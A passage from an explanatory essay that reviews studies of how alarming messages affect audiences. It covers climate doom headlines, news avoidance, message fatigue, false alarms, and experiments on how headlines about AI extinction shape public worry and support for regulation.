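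Both experiments were also very small. With 45 people in two groups, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or more, roughly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. Small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect, because a typical result would be too small to reach it. The student experiment's main claim concerns two endings and two kinds of student, which leaves about 24 people in each combination. Psychologists have since struggled to reproduce several other well-known findings that relied on having participants unscramble sentences.

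Feinberg and Willer accept much of this. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and two colleagues proposed replications with 6,860 participants, about 48 times as many as in the original experiments combined. They called the original studies underpowered and said the validity of the influential results needed reassessing, partly because public opinion had shifted. The 2011 experiments alone are therefore a poor basis for telling a newspaper to avoid dire headlines.

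Even if the results hold up, Witte's model would explain some of them equally well, because it also predicts that people who see a threat and no remedy will turn to denial. The just-world explanation adds that this response depends on how strongly people believe in a just world. The evidence for that addition is the comparison between strong and weak believers, which had the smallest samples.

Later work on related questions gives only modest support to the idea that belief in a just world leads people to reject frightening messages. In *Correlates of climate change skepticism*, Leka and Furnham (2024) gave 502 European adults questionnaires on climate scepticism, belief in a just world and several personality traits. Political ideology was the most consistent predictor of scepticism. They measured the views people already held, so just-world belief might still affect how people react to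 a frightening message. But for campaigners trying to guess which readers will be sceptical, political ideology is probably a better guide than just-world belief.

A related theory holds that people deny environmental problems in order to defend the social system they live in. Feygina and colleagues reported that this resistance disappeared when a message presented environmental action as patriotic and compatible with the existing way of life. A later replication found, as its title says, *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*. But a patriotic appeal of this kind was one of the two approaches that increased effort for a climate charity in the six-country experiment by Cutler and colleagues.

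### Feeling manipulated

People can accept that a danger is real and still object to how a writer presents it. A reader who notices the crying child in the photograph, or the word "apocalypse", may wonder what the writer wants. That could explain why the word "emergency" slightly lowered the credibility of news posts. A similar suspicion lies behind the complaint that AI companies' warnings of extinction are marketing. Unlike reactance, this suspicion can arise without the reader feeling pressured to act.

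In July 2026 Rachel O'Boyle, Tyler Shores and Sander van der Linden published the most direct test, *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*. They recruited 521 British adults, with quotas for age, sex and party. "Inoculation" here means warning people about a manipulative technique, showing them weak examples and explaining the flaws, so that they resist the technique later.

A random half of the participants (257 people) watched a short video warning them about emotional manipulation in news headlines. It gave examples such as using a sad child to lure people into watching something. It then showed how a writer might replace "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse" and noted that this could make people feel hopeless. The control group of 264 watched a video about drawing.

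Everyone then scrolled through a simulated social media feed with 12 headlines: four doom headlines about climate change, four standard climate headlines and four about other subjects. They could like, dislike, share, flag or comment on each one. Afterwards they rated how manipulative the eight climate headlines were, from 1 to 7, and said how often they intended to do nine things that reduce personal carbon emissions, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

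| Result | Drawing video | Warning video |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation rating, standard headlines | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| Left-leaning participants | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| Right-leaning participants | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Manipulation rating, doom headlines | 4.40 | 5.34 |
| Left-leaning participants | 3.99 | 5.18 |
| Right-leaning participants | 4.75 | 5.71 |
| Dislikes of doom headlines, per 100 people | 61 | 108 |
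| Flags on doom headlines, per 100 people | 6 | 23 |
| Shares of doom headlines, per 100 people | 32 | 18 |
| Environmental intentions | 3.28 | 3.32 |

The control group's ratings are the most useful result for an editor because nobody had told its members what to look for. They rated doom headlines as clearly more manipulative than standard ones, by 1.09 points, though the doom headlines' average of 4.40 was only a little above the middle of the scale.

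Left-leaning participants rated doom headlines 1.28 points more manipulative than standard ones, compared with a difference of 0.75 points among right-leaning participants. Right-leaning participants in the control group rated standard climate headlines about as manipulative (4.00) as left-leaning participants rated doom headlines (3.99). A calmer headline might therefore reduce suspicion more on the left than on the right, where a good deal of it would remain.

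### What the warning video changed

The video nearly doubled the gap between the two kinds of headline, from 1.09 to 2.01 points. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because the video told people that swapping "crisis" for "apocalypse" was manipulative, and they then rated similar headlines as manipulative. The wider gap shows that they learned the lesson, but not that the lesson was right, because O'Boyle and colleagues decided in advance which headlines counted as doom.

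The warning about manipulation didn't make people suspicious of all climate news, since the average rating of standard headlines moved only from 3.31 to 3.33. The researchers also found no sign that the video affected right-leaning people differently, but with only 101 of them in the study, they could have missed a modest difference.

Total engagement with doom headlines rose slightly after the video, from 2.02 to 2.24 reactions per person. Dislikes rose by three-quarters and flags almost quadrupled from a very low base, while likes and comments did not change reliably. A platform that counted every reaction as interest might show those headlines to more people, even though readers were mostly objecting to them.

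Sharing fell by more than 40%, but this is the least certain of the changes. The result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers' uncertainty range for the size of the effect includes zero. The feed was also two-thirds climate news, which is rare in practice. Someone who sees a single doom headline among holiday photos may not stop to judge it.

### Does feeling manipulated make people do less?

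In the control group, environmental intentions were 0.13 points lower on the five-point scale for each extra point people gave doom headlines on the manipulation scale. Someone who rated the headlines 6 would, on average, score about 0.4 points lower than someone who rated them 3. That gap is fairly large, since most people's intentions fell within about 0.6 points of the average.

O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that doom messaging "may undermine behavioral intentions" and that communicators should reconsider using it to mobilise people. Their case is reasonable but limited. They hedge the claim with "may", cite Chan and Lin's experiment, in which stronger language reduced intentions, and show that untrained readers notice the difference between doom and standard headlines.

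But the figure of 0.13 is a correlation. Every participant saw the doom headlines, so there was no comparison group to show what people would have intended to do without them. People who care little about climate change probably find doom headlines manipulative and also plan to do little about their emissions, regardless of what they read. Politics could also explain the link, because right-leaning participants rated the headlines as more manipulative and may have had weaker intentions from the start.

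The video is the study's one randomised change in perceived manipulation. It raised the manipulation rating of doom headlines by 0.94 points. If each point really lowered intentions by 0.13, viewers should have ended up about 0.12 points below the control group. They were 0.04 points above it, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, which puts a fall of 0.12 just outside the range.

O'Boyle and colleagues welcome the similar intentions in the two groups as a sign that the video did no harm. The same result counts against the idea that feeling manipulated causes people to do less. That idea could still be right if the video also had a benefit that offset this effect, such as making readers feel less hopeless. Learning to label a headline as manipulative may also be quite different from feeling manipulated by it. Randomly giving some people a feed without doom headlines would be a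 much better test of whether those headlines reduce intentions.

All nine actions concerned people's own emissions, so the study does not show whether someone who distrusts a headline becomes less likely to vote for a climate policy or join a protest.

Counting dislikes and flags as signs of good judgement is also risky, because a manipulative headline isn't necessarily false. It can use a sad child to illustrate an accurate report, and a measured headline can be wrong. Time's headline about climate change accelerating "faster than we can respond" might well seem like doom to someone who has just watched the video, although the temperature record supports the part about acceleration. If that person flags it and a platform then shows it to fewer people, an accurate warning about warming loses readers because of its tone.

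## Does repeated alarm wear people out or make them give up?

In most experiments on alarm, people see one message, or a few in one sitting. A newspaper's regular readers may see hundreds of alarming headlines a year. Each headline could get a few more clicks or shares than a calm one, and the newspaper could still lose those readers by the end of the decade.

Getting tired of a subject is different from giving up on it. Someone who skips every article about climate change may still vote for a carbon tax, and someone who thinks civilisation is finished may read all of them.

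### Message fatigue

Message fatigue is weariness from repeated exposure to similar messages, which leads to inattention or resistance. Jiyeon So, Soela Kim and Heather Cohen published a questionnaire to measure it in 2017. People rate how much they agree that they have heard a message too often and that it is repetitive, exhausting and boring. In a 2018 study of anti-obesity messages, Kim and So found that more fatigued people paid less attention to a new message and showed more reactance to it.

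The questionnaire measures how people feel about the number of messages, which may have little to do with how many they have seen. Someone who dislikes advice about weight might feel they have heard too much of it after two leaflets. Researchers have to control how many messages people see to find out what repetition does.

Ma (2024), in *Framing Climate Change*, tested repeated exposure with adults in China, who read six climate messages adapted from leading Chinese news outlets, one every three days. One group read about effects on themselves, another about effects on society, and a third read a mixture. An older theory predicts an inverted U, in which messages become more persuasive as they grow familiar, then less persuasive as they grow tedious. Ma found no decline, and attitudes, beliefs and intentions to act, in private and in public, were still rising after the sixth message. The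 mixture did slightly better than either type alone.

Message fatigue also rose in all three groups. People can apparently tire of hearing about climate change while becoming more willing to act on it, so a reader's complaint of fatigue doesn't by itself show that coverage has backfired.

However, only 333 of the 750 people who started the study finished it. Suppose the messages raised support by 0.3 points among those who stayed and lowered it by 0.3 among those who left. Ma's results would show a gain of 0.3, even though average support among all 750 had fallen slightly. Every group also received messages, so some of the rise could come from answering the same questions six times. The messages also weren't designed to alarm anyone.

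Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found in a four-wave US experiment, published in 2022, that reading science coverage made people's beliefs about climate change more accurate, including among Republicans. The effect faded over time, and reading sceptical opinion articles also weakened it. An editor who saw concern return to its old level a few weeks after a big story might blame fatigue when the story's effect had just worn off. That mistake could lead the editor to run fewer such stories, when more would be needed to sustain the effect.

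Neither experiment tested months of frightening headlines, which is what critics of alarm have in mind. Six messages in about two weeks is little exposure compared with what people get from a news app.

### Who avoids the news

In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Jim Egan, lead author on the institute's Digital News Report 2026, says that 42% of people across the report's 48 markets sometimes or often avoid the news. The figure was 29% in 2017 and 40% in 2025, and Egan describes the rise since 2025 as basically no change. Denmark and Norway saw quite large increases, perhaps because of what was in the news at the time.

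Estimates of how many people avoid the news depend heavily on how often someone must do it to be counted. In Germany, according to Leibniz-HBI's *News Fatigue*, 72% of adults avoid the news at least occasionally but only 15% do so frequently. Mitali Mukherjee, the Reuters Institute's director, calls avoidance "as much an attitude as it is a behaviour". In the eight countries where the institute tracks climate news, around 90% of people still use some news every week. Many people who avoid the news must therefore do so only some of the time, for example by muting an app or leaving the room during a report on a war, then reading the headlines the next morning.

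The reasons people give for avoiding or cutting back on news support part of the case against alarm. *Ten talking points from the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025* lists the effect on mood first, at 39%, followed by feeling overwhelmed, at 31%. *Indicator 5 news consumption* (2026), from Australia's media regulator, ACMA, covers the 17% of Australian adults who used less news in 2025 than the year before. Of these, 43% found the content too distressing or negative, 38% felt overwhelmed or worn out, and 31% had become less interested. Those who found it too distressing or negative are only about 7% of all Australian adults.

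A low mood is also different from feeling powerless, because someone the news makes miserable may want less of it, while someone who feels powerless may want to know what to do. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that younger people were more likely to say they felt powerless about problems such as economic insecurity and climate change, and more likely to find the news irrelevant to their lives or too hard to follow. Someone avoiding the news to control fear, as Witte's model predicts, could truthfully say either that it lowers their mood or that it makes them feel powerless.

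### Avoiding climate news

General figures on news avoidance are weak evidence about climate news, because people may be avoiding coverage of wars or politicians. In 2022 the Reuters Institute asked about climate news separately in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *How we follow climate change* reports that the share who actively avoided it ranged from 10% in Japan to 41% in India. In seven of the eight countries, this share was within five percentage points of the share who avoided news in general. The survey did not cover news about AI.

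Overall, slightly fewer people avoided climate news than other news. This is only modest evidence that frightening climate stories are not especially likely to drive people away, because much other news is frightening too.

People who avoided climate news gave four main reasons. They found it untrustworthy (27%), thought it contained nothing new (27%), said it lowered their mood (26%) or felt worn out by the amount (25%). In the United States, 39% of avoiders called it untrustworthy, the highest share in any of the eight countries. A calmer tone might win back some people who avoid climate news because it lowers their mood. It would do little for those who think journalists are lying about the climate, and it could leave more people thinking the news contains nothing new.

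*Who Avoids Climate News* (Ejaz, Vu and Fletcher, 2025) compared people who avoid climate news with everyone else in the same eight countries. Avoiders were more often young and more often on the political right, and they tended to have a poor opinion of the news. Emotions played a limited role that varied by country. Ejaz said in summary that worry doesn't make people avoid climate news, and that fear, anger and stress were mostly irrelevant, except in India and Japan.

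This seems to conflict with what avoiders say, since about a quarter of them give their mood as the reason. Both can be true if climate news upsets avoiders and regular readers alike. In the 2022 survey, people who saw climate news every week were as likely to say it depressed them as people who saw it less than once a month. Avoiders may sincerely blame low mood even though others who feel just as low keep reading.

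These are correlations, and people who have avoided climate news for years may feel calm because they avoid it. In that case the survey would understate the role fear played in driving them away. Finding out would require surveying the same people over several years.

### Less climate news to avoid

People are seeing less climate news. The Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* found that 47% of people in the eight countries it surveyed had seen, read or heard climate news in the previous week, down from 55% in 2023. Since 2022, the share has fallen by 15 percentage points in France, 11 in the United States and 7 in the United Kingdom, but has not really changed in Brazil, India or Pakistan.

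Other figures in the report suggest that lost patience does not explain this decline. In every country, roughly three-quarters or more of people said they were at least somewhat interested in climate and environmental news, and interest had changed little except for modest falls in France and Germany. The decline came from people over 45, and television was the only source whose use for climate news had clearly fallen, from 31% to 25%. Younger people were seeing about as much climate news as before, even though they avoid it more and commentators often describe them as the most distressed by it.

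The most likely explanation is that broadcasters covered climate change less. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026) reports a 14% drop from 2024 to 2025 across the 131 newspapers, radio stations and television outlets that an observatory tracks in 59 countries. Coverage fell even though 2025 was the third-warmest year on record and included the Los Angeles fires and a deadly European heatwave.

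A fall in coverage of this size could produce much of the drop in viewing even if nobody changed their viewing habits. Suppose a woman watches the same bulletin every evening, and each bulletin has a 10% chance of carrying a climate story. She has a 52% chance of seeing at least one in a week. If the broadcaster cuts its climate stories by 14%, her chance falls to 47%. A survey of people like her would show a fall of more than five percentage points.

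Max Boykoff, who leads the observatory, gives several reasons for the fall in coverage. Newsrooms have shrunk or merged, the Trump administration has produced many competing stories, and some journalists hesitate to link a fire or a storm to climate change because the subject is so political. Boykoff also thinks editors may sense that their readers are tired of climate stories.

That last reason makes fatigue very hard to measure. If editors believe readers are tired of climate news, they run fewer stories and people read fewer, which seems to confirm the belief even if it is wrong. Researchers could separate fatigue from reduced coverage by counting how many people open each climate story an outlet offers them, instead of how many see one in a week.

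### Is there a finite pool of worry?

People might also lose interest in climate change because something else frightens them more. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have a limited capacity to absorb losses, which recovers with time. This would explain why most of us would rather receive two pieces of terrible news on different days. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change, calling it the "finite pool of worry". If people can only worry so much, worrying more about one danger should make them worry less about others. Weber suggested that Americans' fear of terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had reduced their concern about the environment.

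Unlike message fatigue, the hypothesis predicts that concern will fall even among people who have heard little about climate change lately. It also underlies the complaint that warnings that AI could cause human extinction reduce concern about the harms AI does now.

The Covid-19 pandemic gave almost everyone a new worry at the same time, which made it a test of whether new worries sharply reduce concern about climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had dropped, and participants rated it as a bigger threat than Covid-19.

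Two surveys 14 months apart can miss changes in between. Concern might have risen during the climate protests of 2019 and then fallen back in the spring of 2020, leaving the two results about equal. In 2023, Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues used a better test, looking at how worry about one danger changed with worry about the other. If the simplest version of the hypothesis were right, people who became more worried about the pandemic should have become less worried about climate change. If anything, they became slightly more worried about it, perhaps because one danger makes the whole world feel less safe.

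Sisco and colleagues found that attention to climate change, by contrast, fell as attention to the pandemic rose. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analysed millions of tweets from 2019 to 2021 and also found that people posted less about climate change when the pandemic was worse. They took this as support for a finite pool of worry, but tweets are better evidence of what people are thinking about than of how worried they would say they are.

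Researchers measure worry and attention with different questions. In the Reuters Institute's 2022 survey, at least 75% of people in each country were worried about the effects of climate change on people around the world. When the institute asked for the most important issue facing their country, only 7% in the United Kingdom chose climate change, while about half chose the cost of living. The second question measures salience, or how highly people rank an issue among the problems they care about. Reporting only the 7% could wrongly suggest that Britons had stopped caring about the climate.

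People's capacity for worry does not seem to be finite in any simple sense, but their time and the space on a front page are limited. Campaigners still have a serious problem when climate change is far from voters' minds, because a government can safely ignore a worry that nobody votes on. The cause is competition from other problems, though, and a less alarming headline would not obviously help climate change compete.

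### How many people think it is too late?

In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and produced the most widely quoted figure on climate despair: 56% said climate change made them think that "humanity is doomed". About 75% said the future was frightening, and 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

These numbers are alarming, but "doomed" is vague and the question offered no middle answer. A teenager who expects a hot, poor and violent century might say yes without believing that cutting emissions is pointless. The researchers didn't ask whether it was too late to act.

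Surveys that ask about action find much less fatalism. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities have asked Americans to choose between statements about the prospects for reducing global warming. In 2018, only about one in 20 said that humans could reduce it and would succeed. About half said that humans could but might not do what was needed, and roughly one in ten said that humans couldn't reduce it at all. Most of the pessimists doubted that people would act, rather than that action would work.

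Some people are fatalistic only about their own contribution. In a 2021 British survey by King's College London's Policy Institute and New Scientist, 33% of Generation Z, 32% of millennials and 19% of baby boomers agreed that there was no point in changing their behaviour to tackle climate change because it wouldn't make any difference. People who agree may still support climate laws.

Some pessimistic beliefs about climate change are associated with less willingness to act, and others with more. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019) found that Americans with fatalistic doubts, such as thinking that humans cannot affect the climate, were less supportive of climate policies and less inclined to take political action. Americans who doubted that enough people would act were more supportive and more inclined to act. Both groups would look pessimistic in a poll about the future.

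This suggests that convincing people the problem is insoluble would be harmful, but it doesn't show that alarming news caused the fatalism. Someone who thinks God or nature controls the climate may never have accepted that humans were warming it, and so would have little reason to support a carbon tax whatever the headlines said. Others may decide that action is futile because they dislike the action.

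Charles Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed more than 12,000 people in 32 countries. In 31 of those countries, people who were more anxious about climate change had worse mental wellbeing. But in 24 they also did more for the environment, and in 12 they were more likely to take part in activism. A campaign that frightened people into action could therefore also make them unhappy. Whether that is acceptable is partly a moral question.

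Recent temperatures offer a rough test of the fear that people will give up once the world passes 1.5°C of warming. According to the Reuters Institute, global temperatures were that far above pre-industrial levels in 21 of the 24 months to July 2025. Interest in climate news held roughly steady over that period in most of the eight countries it studied. This is mildly reassuring, although many people probably didn't notice that temperatures had passed 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement limit also refers to a long-term average, so a run of hot months doesn't break it.

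### Do false alarms cost credibility?

Critics of climate deadlines fear that people will stop listening once a few have passed. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this "cry wolf" effect in the laboratory and described the results in a 1984 book. After the experimenter called off an electric shock they were expecting, participants reacted with less fear to the next warning.

Tornado warnings provide a test outside the laboratory, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people than otherwise expected. They did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, but that is the natural explanation.

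Surveys of residents have produced conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other protective action. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), who surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people would protect themselves. Those residents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy. In both studies, people's impressions of the false-alarm rate had little relation to the actual rate, so it is hard to see how they could be keeping count of false alarms.

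Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) varied the rate of false alarms in an experiment where participants decided each day whether to treat roads against ice, with advice from a forecasting system. More false alarms made people modestly less likely to follow the advice. Giving them the probability of freezing, such as a 30% chance that isn't wrong if the roads stay dry, improved their decisions more than reducing the false alarms did.

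This research suggests that false alarms can reduce trust somewhat, though usually less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. The findings may not apply well to climate change. People learn within an hour whether a tornado has hit their street, and a family that sheltered unnecessarily has lost little. But people can't directly observe whether a climate deadline was right, and acting on the warning can mean years of higher taxes.

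David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 predictions had passed, and all 48 had failed. About 43% of the 79 predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Rode and Fischbeck argue that such failures make the public less likely to believe sound forecasts.

The count is damning for the people who made those predictions, but it doesn't measure how well climate scientists forecast. Rode and Fischbeck collected only predictions of apocalypse, and any whose date had passed must have failed, since the world has not ended. They did not include ordinary temperature projections. They also did not measure whether readers remembered the failures or trusted anyone less because of them.

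Public trust shows no sign of collapse. Across the Reuters Institute's eight countries, the share of people who trusted scientists for climate information rose from 68% in 2022 to 71% in 2025. Trust in the news media on the subject was stable in most of the countries. The average could hide a loss of trust among people who were already doubtful. They are also the most likely to hear about failed predictions, because opponents of climate policy like to collect them. Most readers may also blame a missed deadline on the politician or campaigner who announced it rather than on scientists.

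The risk to credibility should be greatest for warnings that give a date but no probability. The 2023 statement on AI extinction gave neither, so the passage of time cannot prove it wrong. A forecaster who names the year in which AI will kill everyone risks their credibility in the same way as the forecasters in Rode and Fischbeck's collection.

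## What do headlines about AI catastrophe do to readers?

When researchers began testing warnings about AI extinction, few people could have grown tired of them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports that only about 7% of Americans surveyed in December 2022 included AI when naming three events that could cause human extinction within a century. By April 2023, the figure was 12%. The early experiments therefore mostly measured first impressions of these warnings, whereas readers of climate news had already spent decades forming a view.

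### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. If this "distraction hypothesis" is right, people who read extinction headlines should worry less about present harms such as bias than people who read nothing.

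Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people. They published their hypotheses beforehand. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with the opening of its story. Other groups read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. The headlines were probably calmer than "Humanity Faces Doom" as a result.

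Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024. Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with seeing no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
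|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI is capable of existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI is capable of present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI is capable of present harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

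The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe. The average rise of 0.28 is what we would see if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one point and the other 72 did not move. The result could therefore be consistent with the view of Trippenbach and colleagues that most people dismiss extinction messages. But on average, readers did not become more sceptical than people who had read nothing.

Only one result supports the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of 10, though this difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). It could be a contrast effect, in which biased hiring software seems less serious after five headlines about human extinction. But the same group also rated present harms as more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the distraction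 hypothesis.

The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had people rate every listed harm instead of one of each kind. The estimate was a rise of 0.11, with an implied range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as Study 2's. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so chance could easily have produced one odd result. But Study 3 included no Britons, so a real effect confined to Britain is also possible.

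The questions have weaknesses too. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, which mixes up two judgements, so Hoes and Gilardi added separate questions on likelihood and impact. But people rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, as about the same as that of present harms. Taken literally, this would make extinction no worse than misinformation. People probably let their doubts about whether a catastrophe would happen affect their answers about how bad it would be.

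In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The experiments support this for individual readers, who can apparently worry about both current risks and future catastrophes. Similarly, in the pandemic research, people who became more worried about Covid-19 did not become less worried about climate change.

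Headlines about AI catastrophe could still distract institutions even if they don't distract readers. If a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings on AI a year and devotes four to extinction, only six remain for everything else, even if every member is as worried about biased software as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Many critics care most about these institutional effects, which a survey of newspaper readers can't measure.

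### Fear, hope and a mixture of both

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested whether the emotional tone of a warning about AI matters. Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe because people misuse them or because nobody can control them. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. The control group did not read the article.

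The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. After the fear article, 9% of people called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The share who called the risk "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. This second difference matters more for the backfire claim, because if fear drives people into denial, more of them should have given the lowest answer.

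Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, and this limited its effect on perceived risk. The control group had no article to rate, so the experiment shows only that fear reduced credibility somewhat compared with hope, not whether a neutral account of the same dangers would have seemed more credible.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three could have been due to chance. With about 300 people per group, the margin of error on the gap between two articles is roughly 0.16 standard deviations, so the hope article may have a modest advantage or none. An automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Roniger posted the results, nevertheless states that a more hopeful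 appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

Roniger attributes the hope article's slight lead partly to its credibility and partly to readers' belief that regulation would work, which fits the efficacy theories of fear. Fear also helped, since readers who felt more of it supported regulation more.

The articles' effects differed more clearly on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear article raised support the most, while feelings of hope were associated with less support. Someone who has just read that researchers are making the technology safer has less reason to want them to stop. A campaigner who adds hope to every message may therefore lose some support for the most drastic demands.

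Roniger also notes that Republicans already saw the risk as higher than others did but supported regulation less. If that holds more widely, frightening them further would be unlikely to win their support for a regulator. They would need a reason to think regulation is a good response to a danger they already accept.

Roniger asks readers to treat the results with some caution, having never run a study of this kind before and having had only a summer to do it. Roniger also admits to testing too many things without robust hypotheses and finding it hard to choose between statistical analyses. In a reply to the post, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that each emotion had only one article, so something else about the articles could explain the differences. The explanations based on emotion are even weaker, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions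 people felt. People who felt afraid may have been more inclined to support regulation before they read anything.

### Before and after a book talk

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote it, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then asked Soares questions and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after the event.

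The survey asked 89 people twice for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but a few people crossing the 60% line can move it that far. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median is the midpoint of the range chosen by the 45th person when the answers are put in order.

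Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Newcomers moved most, and these differences are probably more informative than the median.

| How much people had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
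| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts came from only two people, both self-described experts, so it isn't evidence that expertise makes people resist the argument. Newcomers may have had more to learn, and they also gained the most confidence in their estimates. The share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

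The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed at least somewhat with that statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The event's title would have put off many people who think the idea is silly. Kestin and Soares found that people's starting estimates did not predict who changed their mind, but the audience probably included too few firm sceptics to show how they respond.

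Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper measuring the talk's effect, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the survey. The paper does list most of its own weaknesses. One is that people who have just heard an hour-long argument may feel they ought to give the answer it supports, even anonymously.

The survey had no control group either. This matters less than it would for two surveys months apart, since little else could have changed the audience's views in an hour. But answering the same question twice can itself change people's answers, as AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows. This informal poll asked Americans for the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each of them one argument, and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15%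 lowered it. As a control, some read that AI might contribute substantially to music production. This control performed much like the real arguments, and people rated it the third most compelling.

The changes at Harvard were far more lopsided, with 29 up and 6 down, so noise is unlikely to explain them. Social pressure and a receptive audience could still explain them.

In an earlier and much smaller round of the AI Impacts poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. The pollsters think the counterarguments caused this, because estimates rose overall in the round without them. Harvard's audience also heard counterarguments but still mostly moved upwards, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. An alarming news story that ends by quoting a sceptic may affect readers differently from one that lets the alarmed scientist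 reply.

The poll's least effective argument was that experts take the risk seriously. It cited a "substantial" chance of extinction, for example 5%, but participants' estimates before reading it averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. One commenter suggested that people had moved towards the experts' number. If so, a headline such as "Scientists see 5% chance of AI extinction" could lower perceived risk among readers who had guessed higher. This would count as a backfire by the definition used for climate messages, but those readers would be responding sensibly to information rather than recoiling from alarm.

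In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven real news articles or videos about human extinction from AI, with 50 people seeing each. Average concern rose after every item, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The two Fox News items produced the smallest increases, and fewer of the people who saw them trusted the outlet. A Time essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest rise in the average estimate of how likely AI was to cause extinction, at 11 points.

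These figures also come from a before-and-after survey without a control group, and from an organisation that wants such warnings to work. Some of the survey's questions came close to testing reading comprehension, because someone who has just read an article saying AI could cause extinction will naturally list AI as a possible cause.

### Warnings about lesser harms

Other experiments have compared how warnings about AI and praise for it affect support for policies and willingness to use AI. Most of them didn't mention extinction.

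In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text about AI's effects on the environment. Positive texts described energy savings, and negative ones described AI's electricity use and emissions. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist.

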